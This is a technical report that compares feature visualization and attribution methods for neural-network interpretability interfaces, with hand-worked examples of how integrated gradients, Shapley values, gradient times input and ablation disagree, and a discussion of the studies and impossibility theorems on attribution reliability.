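# Comparing feature visualization and attribution methods as parts of interpretability tools

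## The parts of an interpretability interface and the claim that they can be exchanged

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and training on examples sets its numerical parameters, called weights. Reading the weights directly explains very little, so researchers have built tools that turn what happens inside a network into something a person can inspect. These tools rely largely on two kinds of technique. Feature visualization produces pictures of what a part of the network responds to, and attribution scores how much each part contributed to a particular output. Both come in many competing versions, and anyone building a tool has to choose a version of each.

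*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating feature visualization and attribution methods as parts that a designer can combine and exchange. The article, published in Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams, presents a family of displays for one image classifier. It also claims that a designer could replace the attribution method with nearly any other, and this claim prompts most of the comparisons described below. Judging it requires some knowledge of what the parts compute.

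### Layers, units and activations

The classifier is GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the 2014 ImageNet competition in image recognition and described that year in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. It has 22 layers with weights, and each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced.

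A layer of this kind of network applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image, so its output is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give the position, and the third, the channel, identifies the detector. Much of the 2018 article concerns a layer in the upper middle of the network called mixed4d. Szegedy and colleagues list this layer's output as 14 by 14 by 528 in their table of the architecture, so a single photograph produces 528 numbers at each of 196 positions, or 103,488 in total.

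Each of those numbers is an activation, the value that a component takes on a given input. A unit is any component whose response can be read as a number, such as a single neuron (one channel at one position) or a whole channel across all positions. A feature is the pattern that a unit responds to. The term also covers patterns that correspond to a combination of units, which can be pictured as a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

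People can interpret the network's input and output without help, because pixels are colours and outputs are named categories. The middle layers have no such labels. In a post that accompanied the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) gave the example of "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert. They wanted a display that would show users that the floppy-ear detector had fired, and that this had raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Their demonstration photograph shows a puppy and a kitten side by side.

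### Giving a unit a picture

Training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization freezes the weights and adjusts the image. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on an image $x$. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, state the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a natural one. The procedure starts from random noise. At each step it computes the gradient of the activation, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose, and it moves the image a little way in that direction while also moving it to lower the penalty:

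$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step sizes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps for each picture in *Feature Visualization*, the predecessor of the 2018 article. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still starts from the same definition, maximization by gradient ascent.

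In practice, the quality of the images depends mostly on the penalty. Without it, the procedure finds images full of fine-grained noise that excite the unit strongly but show nothing recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a network classified as a bell pepper, though no person would recognise it as one. Researchers have tried many remedies, such as penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes could build up. They also took their steps in a transformed colour and frequency space, which suppresses noise further. Their recipe has no separate term $R$, but it serves the same purpose.

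Others train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce. The results look much better but are harder to interpret because, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the second network. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) extends this concern to every penalty of this sort, on the grounds that each is an interpretation applied before the viewer has seen anything. So two competent people can visualize the same unit and get different pictures, partly for reasons unrelated to the unit.

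An alternative to synthesizing an image is to use dataset examples, which are real images that strongly activate the unit. They are found by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those with the highest activations. This needs no penalty and always yields natural images. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. They add that the common practice of looking at the top nine images may reveal only one of several things that activate the unit. A synthesized image is less ambiguous, because optimization should add a branch only if the branch raises the activation. Dataset examples are better at showing the range of a unit's responses, since they can include images that activate it moderately or barely, whereas optimization usually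 produces one extreme case.

An example in *Feature Visualization* shows why the choice matters for an interface. Plain optimization of unit 143 in the layer mixed4a produced an image with eyes and downward curves, from which a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesized several images at once, with an added term that rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, which made fur texture the better guess. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. An interface that used plain optimization and had room for only one icon per channel would have shown the image that suggested a dog's head.

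### Scoring a unit's contribution

A picture of a floppy ear tells the user nothing about whether the ear mattered to the answer. For that the interface uses attribution. In all their displays Olah and colleagues estimate the effect of a unit on an output as its activation multiplied by the gradient:

$$A_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ on this photograph, and $y$ is the output of interest, such as the network's raw score for a category before the scores are converted into probabilities. The gradient is the rate at which $y$ changes as $a_i$ increases. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4, and each further point of activation would add 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever". Its attribution to that category is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If each further point would subtract 0.25 from the score for "tiger cat", its attribution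 to that category is 4 × (−0.25) = −1. Adding a channel's attributions over all positions gives a score for the channel, and adding the attributions of all channels at one position gives a score for the position.

A more direct way to find out what a unit contributes is to remove it. Ablation replaces a component with a baseline, a value that stands for its absence (often zero), and measures how the output changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of university course notes, describes the version for text, which removes a word, runs the model again and records the drop in probability. The notes also list two drawbacks. Every component needs its own run, and removing things can create inputs unlike those the model normally receives. Ablating the neurons in mixed4d one at a time would take 103,488 runs for one photograph, while activation times gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass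 through the network.

If $y$ changes linearly as $a_i$ goes from its actual value to zero, the product equals the effect of ablating the unit to zero. In the example above, removing the neuron would then lower the Labrador score by exactly 2. If the slope changes along the way, the product only approximates this effect, possibly poorly. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the same kind of approximation for a related procedure that swaps in activations from another input. He assumes that the model is locally linear in its activations, which lets him estimate the effect of every such swap from two forward passes and one backward pass.

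Activation times gradient is one of many attribution formulas, and different formulas can rank the same components differently. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, divides the methods into those that alter the input and those that use gradients. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) finds that work on attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components uses the same few techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation). Methods that share these techniques can still give different answers, so they are not necessarily interchangeable.

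### Assembling the display

In the simplest display in the 2018 article, the user points at a place in the photograph, and the interface sorts a layer's activations at that position by size and puts beside each one an icon of the corresponding channel, made by feature visualization. Olah and colleagues call this a semantic dictionary. The icons for the puppy's head include what look like floppy ears, snouts and fur. They argue against using words in place of icons because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and a verbal label would merge them.

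A second display shows a grid of pictures for the whole photograph, one for each position. Each picture is synthesized from all the activations at that position together and is drawn larger where the activations are stronger. A viewer can compare the grids for successive layers to follow the change from edges to textures to ears and snouts.

The next part is attribution, which is usually presented as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the pixels that contributed most to the output. Olah and colleagues consider the pixel a poor unit because its meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and changes with trivial adjustments such as brightness. They compute attribution at the hidden layers instead, where a user can learn whether the floppy ear at a certain position mattered. In the channel version, the interface ranks a layer's channels by their attribution to the output and shows the icons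 of the top ones. Pointing at an icon shows a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel is active, along with the categories it supports. Clicking on it shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to it and the channels in later layers that it most supports. These links between layers are also computed by attribution, with the activation of a later component in place of $y$.

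By this point there is too much to look at. Olah and colleagues estimate that auditing the long tail of channels with slight effects would take a person hours. Summing over positions or over channels shortens the list but discards information. Summing over positions gives a ranking of channels that no longer shows where the ear was, while the map of positions produced by summing over channels doesn't identify it as an ear.

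Their remedy is to let an algorithm choose the groups. They flatten the block of activations into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, which for mixed4d is 196 by 528. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

$$M \approx S\,C$$

With six groups, $S$ is 196 by 6 and records how strongly each group is present at each position, while $C$ is 6 by 528 and records which channels make up each group. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers. This constraint makes the approximation somewhat worse but, in the experience of Olah and colleagues, makes the groups more independent and more meaningful. The user has six groups to consider, each with its own synthesized icon and an attribution computed by summing activation times gradient over all the group's entries.

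The grouping holds for only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own factorization. The groups also depend on which table one factorizes. Groups from the activations are suited to showing what the network detected, groups from the gradients to showing what would change its behaviour, and groups from the attributions to showing what caused the behaviour at hand.

Olah and colleagues fit these displays into a general scheme in which an interface is a collection of elements. Each element has a content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as synthesized icons or an ordinary chart. Each also has a substrate, which is a layer of the network divided into neurons, positions, channels or computed groups. Operations such as filtering connect the elements. In these terms, the display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" takes the channels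 of mixed4d, presents them as synthesized icons, filters them by attribution to the two categories and adds a heatmap of activations when the user points at an icon. A designer can use the scheme to list combinations nobody has tried. The scheme also transfers to other models. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an interface that applies attribution and matrix factorization to a model trained to play the video game CoinRun, and uses it to trace the causes of particular failures.

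### The case for exchanging the parts

The scheme specifies what goes in each part of the interface but not which method produces it. An icon can come from any procedure that yields a picture for a unit, and a ranking from any procedure that yields a number for a unit. Olah and colleagues chose synthesized images for their dictionaries to avoid spurious correlations, "but one could use other methods". They write that no attribution method is clearly right, and perhaps none of the existing ones is quite right, but that for the purposes of their article "the exact approach taken to attribution doesn't matter". They say a reader could substitute almost any other technique, and that interfaces built on attribution will improve as attribution does. They call trying the alternatives "an immediate next step".

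This claim can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that the parts fit together, so the software will run with any method that returns a number for each channel. The article makes a good case for that, and the phrase about its own purposes suggests that the claim was meant to go little further. The ambitious reading is that a user who investigates the puppy will reach equally sound conclusions whichever method the interface uses. The article doesn't test this, and could hardly do so, because every display in it uses the same approach to attribution, linear approximation.

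For attribution to positions, Olah and colleagues changed that approach so that noise would not dominate their demonstrations. They report in a note that max pooling, which some of GoogLeNet's layers use to keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, puts noise and checkerboard patterns into the gradients. The true gradient goes entirely to the largest value in a neighbourhood. They instead shared it among the values in proportion to their activations, and they cancelled out the checkerboards. The change was sensible, but it also means that two versions of one formula gave visibly different maps, and the researchers chose between them partly by how the maps looked.

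### Two doubts about trust

Olah and colleagues devote a section of the article to whether these displays can be trusted, and they raise two doubts. The first is about the icons. A semantic dictionary assumes that a unit means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, and that its icon shows this meaning accurately. They think this is true of many units in GoogLeNet, partly because they had visualized the units without a learned model of natural images, so whatever appeared in a picture was there because it raised the activation. They had also looked at real images across the range of activations and synthesized deliberately varied examples. But they found many exceptions. One unit in the layer mixed4e responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. They suggest that an interface could show several pictures for such a unit, or replace single units with combinations that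 separate the meanings. GoogLeNet is also a favourable case, since they chose it because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, and they did not know why they are.

The other doubt concerns attribution. They cite research that found many current techniques unreliable, and they concede that the whole idea might be flawed. When inputs interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit, and the answer can depend on the order or route by which one imagines switching them on, which they call path dependence. They say this is clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping there is simple and "essentially linear". For layers further apart, in their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels.

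In GoogLeNet, a layer such as mixed4d is a module of several parallel branches, which complicates the argument about adjacent layers. In the design of Szegedy and colleagues, one branch has a single set of weights, two have two sets in succession, and another combines max pooling with a set of weights. A rectifier follows every set and turns negative values into zero. The module is therefore linear in pieces. For small changes around the given photograph, it behaves exactly like a linear map, and the gradient gives that map correctly. Removing a unit altogether is a larger change that can push a later value below zero or change which value the max pooling selects, and either switch changes the slope. "Essentially linear" is therefore an estimate that such switches are rare or minor between neighbouring modules. That may well be right, but Olah and colleagues give no count.

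The argument holds without qualification at the end of the network. GoogLeNet's last module is followed by only two linear steps, an average over positions and one layer of weights. For a unit in that module, activation times gradient therefore equals the effect that ablating the unit to zero has on a category's raw score. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) reaches a compatible result for groups of activations like those from matrix factorization. Optimal methods exist for scoring their importance when the groups are extracted from the penultimate layer.

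The article's central display is in neither of these safe places. It ranks the channels of mixed4d by their attribution to the final categories. Three more modules, a max-pooling step and the final layer separate the two, which makes seven successive layers of weights by Szegedy and colleagues' count. The only support offered for the claim over that distance is the remark about experience. Olah and colleagues report no measurements, and they don't give a set of photographs, a list of the methods compared or a figure for consistency. They also don't say whether the attributions were consistent with those from other methods, other routes or other images. They had spent years looking at this network, so their remark deserves attention and may be true, but it is a weak basis for telling other designers that their choice of method will not matter.

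The article also sets a demanding standard for judging interfaces. The information that a trustworthy interface displays should not lead users to false conclusions about the model. Olah and colleagues compare this with a principle that Jock Mackinlay formulated for charts in 1986, and they grant that their own displays have room to improve. Accurate numbers are not enough to meet the standard. A user could see an accurate ranking and still conclude that the floppy ear determined the model's output, when dozens of channels below the cut-off together contributed as much.

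### Three tests of a substitution

In this report, a substitution means replacing one method in an interface with another of the same kind and leaving the rest unchanged. The claim that it doesn't matter which method a designer uses can mean three things, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

Agreement is how similar two methods' outputs are for the same model and input. For attribution, one can compare the two rankings of channels or count how many channels appear in both top tens. The count is the better measure if the display shows only ten. Pictures are harder to compare, since two images of a floppy ear may differ in almost every pixel. Agreement is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, it proves little about correctness, since two methods that share an error will agree.

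A designer deciding which of two conflicting rankings to believe needs to measure their faithfulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, as judged by a stated test. One such test is to ablate the channels that a method ranks highest and check whether the output changes as much as the scores predict. For a synthesized picture, one might check whether it helps to pick out the natural images that excite the unit. The test has to be stated because the result can depend on its details. For example, ablating to zero and ablating to an average value are different interventions, and a method may do well on one and badly on the other.

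Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a defined task, such as predicting the classifier's answer on a new photograph or finding a fault in the classifier. Only an experiment with people can measure usefulness, and it need not follow the other two. Two methods may disagree about the fortieth channel without affecting anyone's decision, and a faithful explanation may be too intricate to help. Mackinlay's principle, as Olah and colleagues apply it, also requires such an experiment, since whether a display misleads depends on what its users come to believe.

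## Attribution methods that disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods disagree even about functions small enough to work out by hand. The disagreement in these cases comes from the formulas, which measure different things, and not from noise or the difficulty of understanding a large network. Most published comparisons are of scores for a model's inputs, such as pixels, words or the entries on a loan application, but the same formulas apply to hidden-layer activations.

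### Four formulas and their baselines

Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, $x_i$ one of its $d$ inputs and $x'_i$ the baseline value of that input. Gradient times input is the formula that Olah and colleagues used for units, with inputs in place of activations:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Its implied baseline is zero, since it approximates ablation to zero. Single ablation measures the fall in the output directly, for whatever baseline the user chooses:

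$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, collects gradients along a route. All the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and the method averages the gradient over the journey:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

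The user has to supply the baseline, often a black image or a row of zeros.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way of dividing winnings among players. Suppose the inputs arrive one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in the output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

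$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already added, and $v(S)$ is the output when only that group is present. The simplest version sets the absent inputs to a fixed baseline. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) usually replaces them with values drawn from a dataset and averages the outputs. The formula requires $v$ for every group, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the sum by sampling.

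### Two functions worked by hand

The product $f = ab$ equals 6 at $a = 2$, $b = 3$, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. Gradient times input gives each input a score of 6, because the gradient is $b = 3$ for $a$ and $a = 2$ for $b$. Ablation also gives each input 6, because setting either one to zero reduces the product to zero. Integrated gradients gives each input 3. It averages the gradients along the path from the baseline, where the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for $b$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. The Shapley value is also 3 for each input, because an input adds 0 to the product when it is included first and 6 when it is included second.

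For $f = \min(1, a+b)$ at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, the output is 1, and either input alone would produce it. The function is flat around this point, so both gradients are zero. Ablating one input changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. On the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the sum reaches 1 at the halfway point. Each gradient is 1 before that and 0 afterwards, so integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each input. Shapley values also give 0.5 to each, because the input added first gets all the credit and each input is first in half of the orderings.

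| Method | $ab$ at (2, 3) | $\min(1, a+b)$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Single ablation | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Adding $a$ before $b$ | (0, 6) | (1, 0) |

Each of these numbers is correct for what its method measures. Ablation measures how the output changes when one input is removed and the other stays, and for the second function the output doesn't change. Gradient times input extrapolates from the slope at the actual point, so it reliably describes only the effect of a slight change. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the whole change from the baseline among the inputs, which is why their scores add up to 6 and to 1. Adding $a$ before $b$ shows what each input contributes in that order.

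This difference would affect what users see in an interface. Suppose a floppy-ear channel and a snout channel are each enough for "Labrador retriever", as $a$ and $b$ are in the second function. A display that ranks channels by activation times gradient would score both at zero and might leave them out. A display that ranks by Shapley values would show both, and a user might wrongly expect removing either one to lower the category's score.

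The last row of the table is an example of the path dependence that worried Olah and colleagues. Adding $a$ before $b$ follows a path that raises $a$ from 0 to 2 while $b$ stays at zero, and then raises $b$. Summing gradients along this path gives (0, 6), while the diagonal gives (3, 3). Integrated gradients uses the diagonal, and Shapley values average over every path that switches the inputs on one at a time. The two methods agree for both functions in the table but differ for $f = a^2b$ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Gradient times input gives (2, 1) there, and ablation gives (1, 1). Attributions can also depend on the baseline. For the product at (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes both integrated gradients and Shapley values from (3, 3) to (2, 3).

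### How often practitioners meet the problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how much attribution methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable and instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

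The researchers turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, which they call feature agreement because they call an input a feature, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two methods have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Three stricter versions count a shared input only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs, one by Spearman's rank correlation and one by the fraction of input pairs that both methods put in the same order.

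The study compared six attribution methods. Four were based on gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two were KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by sampling, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of the input. The data included records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each (COMPAS), records of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs, 127,600 sentences from news articles, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-18, an image network.

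For the neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases. Disagreement was worse for text. Most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Some pairs consistently agreed closely, notably the gradient with SmoothGrad and gradient times input with integrated gradients.

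On the defendants' data, the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Two random rankings would share 71 per cent of their top five on average, so a fairly high overlap there is little evidence that the methods agree. Some of the measured disagreement is also not a real conflict, because the methods measure different things. For $f = 2a + 3b$ at (10, 1), the gradient is (2, 3) and gradient times input is (20, 3). The rankings are opposite, but both are correct, because $b$ has the steeper slope and $a$ contributes more to the total.

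Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the defendants' model to 25 participants from universities and companies. In 68 per cent of the responses, participants judged that the pair mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly another third concerned a match with intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86 per cent without a principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. None of the prompts had a known right answer, so the results don't show whether participants chose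 well.

Work from 2026 extends this study without replicating it. *XALIGN* (2026) presents case studies, including one on German credit data, in which LIME and two versions of SHAP give scores that differ in size or even sign. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP alone. Retraining the model tended to cause more of this disagreement on small datasets, while SHAP's random sampling tended to cause more of it on large ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when a model receives age in bands instead of years. SHAP's score for age shifted 3.0 to 14.1 times as much as LIME's, though the paper attributes this partly to how the two methods define a score. LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. Some of the apparent disagreement between methods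 may therefore be random variation, which a designer can reduce by drawing more samples.

More agreement between attribution methods would not settle which one to trust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that its explanations agree, which makes the amount of disagreement adjustable. This training changes the model but does not show whether any of the methods describes it correctly. Attribution methods for the internal components of language models have also been found to agree without being causally accurate.

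### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offered an account of why the methods disagree. (Han and Lakkaraju had also worked on the study of practitioners.) They show that eight methods, among them all four above, do the same job: each fits a simple model $g$, here a linear one, to the network's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input:

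$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

The distribution $Z$ determines which altered copies of the input count as neighbours, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on those copies. The plain gradient comes from adding random noise and shrinking it to zero. Integrated gradients comes from multiplying the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, which gives points on the line between the input and a zero baseline. Gradient times input uses only multipliers close to 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and single ablation switch off different combinations of input features and weight them differently. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction because each accurately approximates $f$ on a different set of altered inputs.

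Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is accurate everywhere. If a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood of inputs, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it. A user may not care about that neighbourhood, so the result is mainly an argument against looking for a best method without specifying which changes to the input matter.

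Their experiments support this. For a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics, they altered the inputs that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set those inputs to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, ablation, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best therefore depended on the test, an early sign that criteria of faithfulness can conflict.

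They also propose choosing methods that recover the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, this rule favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, since the other methods return weights multiplied by inputs. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know slopes, but someone who wants to know what made up the total of 23 in the linear example above needs (20, 3), which fails the rule.

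### Axioms as a defence

Another argument for integrated gradients and Shapley values is based on axioms, which are properties that any good attribution supposedly has. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the usual ones. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Gradient times input and ablation break this rule for both functions in the table. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for an input that changes the prediction. Gradient times input breaks it for $\min(1, a)$ at $a = 2$, where the input raises the output from 0 to 1 but the slope is zero. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for two models that compute the same function, even if their code or weights differ. Symmetry requires equal scores for inputs that play the same part, and the dummy axiom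 requires a score of zero for an input that plays no part. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score comes from its own function alone.

The axioms rule out some methods but still allow more than one. Adding the inputs in a fixed order and crediting each with the change it causes satisfies completeness, and only symmetry excludes it. For $a^2b$ at (1, 1), Shapley values treat the inputs as symmetric because each contributes nothing without the other, while integrated gradients does not because swapping them changes the function. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one to satisfy a short list of axioms, but the proof takes $v$ as given, and defining $v$ requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose $f = a$, and $b$ always equals $a$ in the data, with both at 1 or −1 equally often. At (1, 1), filling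 in the absent input independently gives scores of (1, 0). Filling it in with the value that the present input implies gives (0.5, 0.5), which credits $b$ even though $f$ does not depend on it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their conclusion does not settle what a user may infer from a score that satisfies the axioms.

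### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, address that question for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They consider a user who sees the score for one input feature and must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the case being explained, for example that raising the feature slightly raises the output or that it lowers it.

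For example, let $f$ be a function of one input, with a baseline of 0, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 2$. Completeness requires a score of 2 at $x = 1$ whether the function is rising, falling or flat there, because the score depends only on the function's values at the endpoints. The linearity axiom extends this to models with many inputs, since if a model depends on only one input, that input must get the same score as it would in the one-input function.

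The general theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range of interest, as a black image or a training set normally does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which networks built from rectifiers can do. Under these assumptions, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore share a score, and no rule for reading the scores can tell them apart. In the usual terms for evaluating a test,

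$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, and both refer to the worst model in the class. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves equality.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also checked averages. For a simple family of one-input polynomials, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution scores could show if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad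 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each input was a single pixel, so the result is limited evidence about whole channels.

Their alternative is to run the model on altered inputs and look at the outputs. To check whether moving one input by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, their formula requires about five random trials for a 92 per cent chance of detection, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of trials grows quickly when inputs are varied together, and they estimate that ten inputs would require roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90 per cent.

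The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of one class of methods, even if all those methods agree. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe it as proof that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. The scores still serve their original purpose, since (3, 3) remains a valid division of 6, but the theorem undermines a common use of them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That doesn't follow, because a zero can also result from effects that cancel between the baseline and the actual case.

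Gradient times input and ablation are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to an input. Ablation queries the model directly, so its score is exact for the one change it makes. If a designer knows that the output is a linear function of the inputs and the baseline is zero, they can use any of the four methods, because the scores are identical. A category's raw score in GoogLeNet is such a function of the last module's outputs.

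Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that might be the model, where complexity means the set's capacity to fit random labels. If all one knows is that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative, because one can adjust any other differentiable function very close to that input so that it matches the gradient, without changing it elsewhere. SHAP scores are also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative under restrictions, such as bounds on the model's slope and curvature or a limit on the depth of the tree. Günther and colleagues call current explanations meaningless without such guarantees, which seems too strong, since a gradient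 still correctly describes the model at the point where it was computed. But a user who wants to apply it to nearby inputs needs evidence that the model is smooth there.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents a theorem that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument starts from the fact that several equally good models can rely on different inputs. The theorem therefore limits attempts to explain a prediction task through a single trained model, but a team that wants to understand one particular network can accept an explanation that would change if they trained another.

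### When a small change to the input changes the attribution

A single method can also give different answers for two nearly identical inputs. For $\min(1, a+b)$ at (0.49, 0.49), gradient times input gives (0.49, 0.49). At (0.51, 0.51) the sum has passed 1, so the slope is zero and the method gives (0, 0), although the output has risen only from 0.98 to 1. The scores from the other three methods stay between 0.49 and 0.50. Networks built from rectifiers contain many such corners, where the slope changes abruptly. In an attack on attribution, an attacker searches for an image close to the original that has the same predicted category but a very different attribution map.

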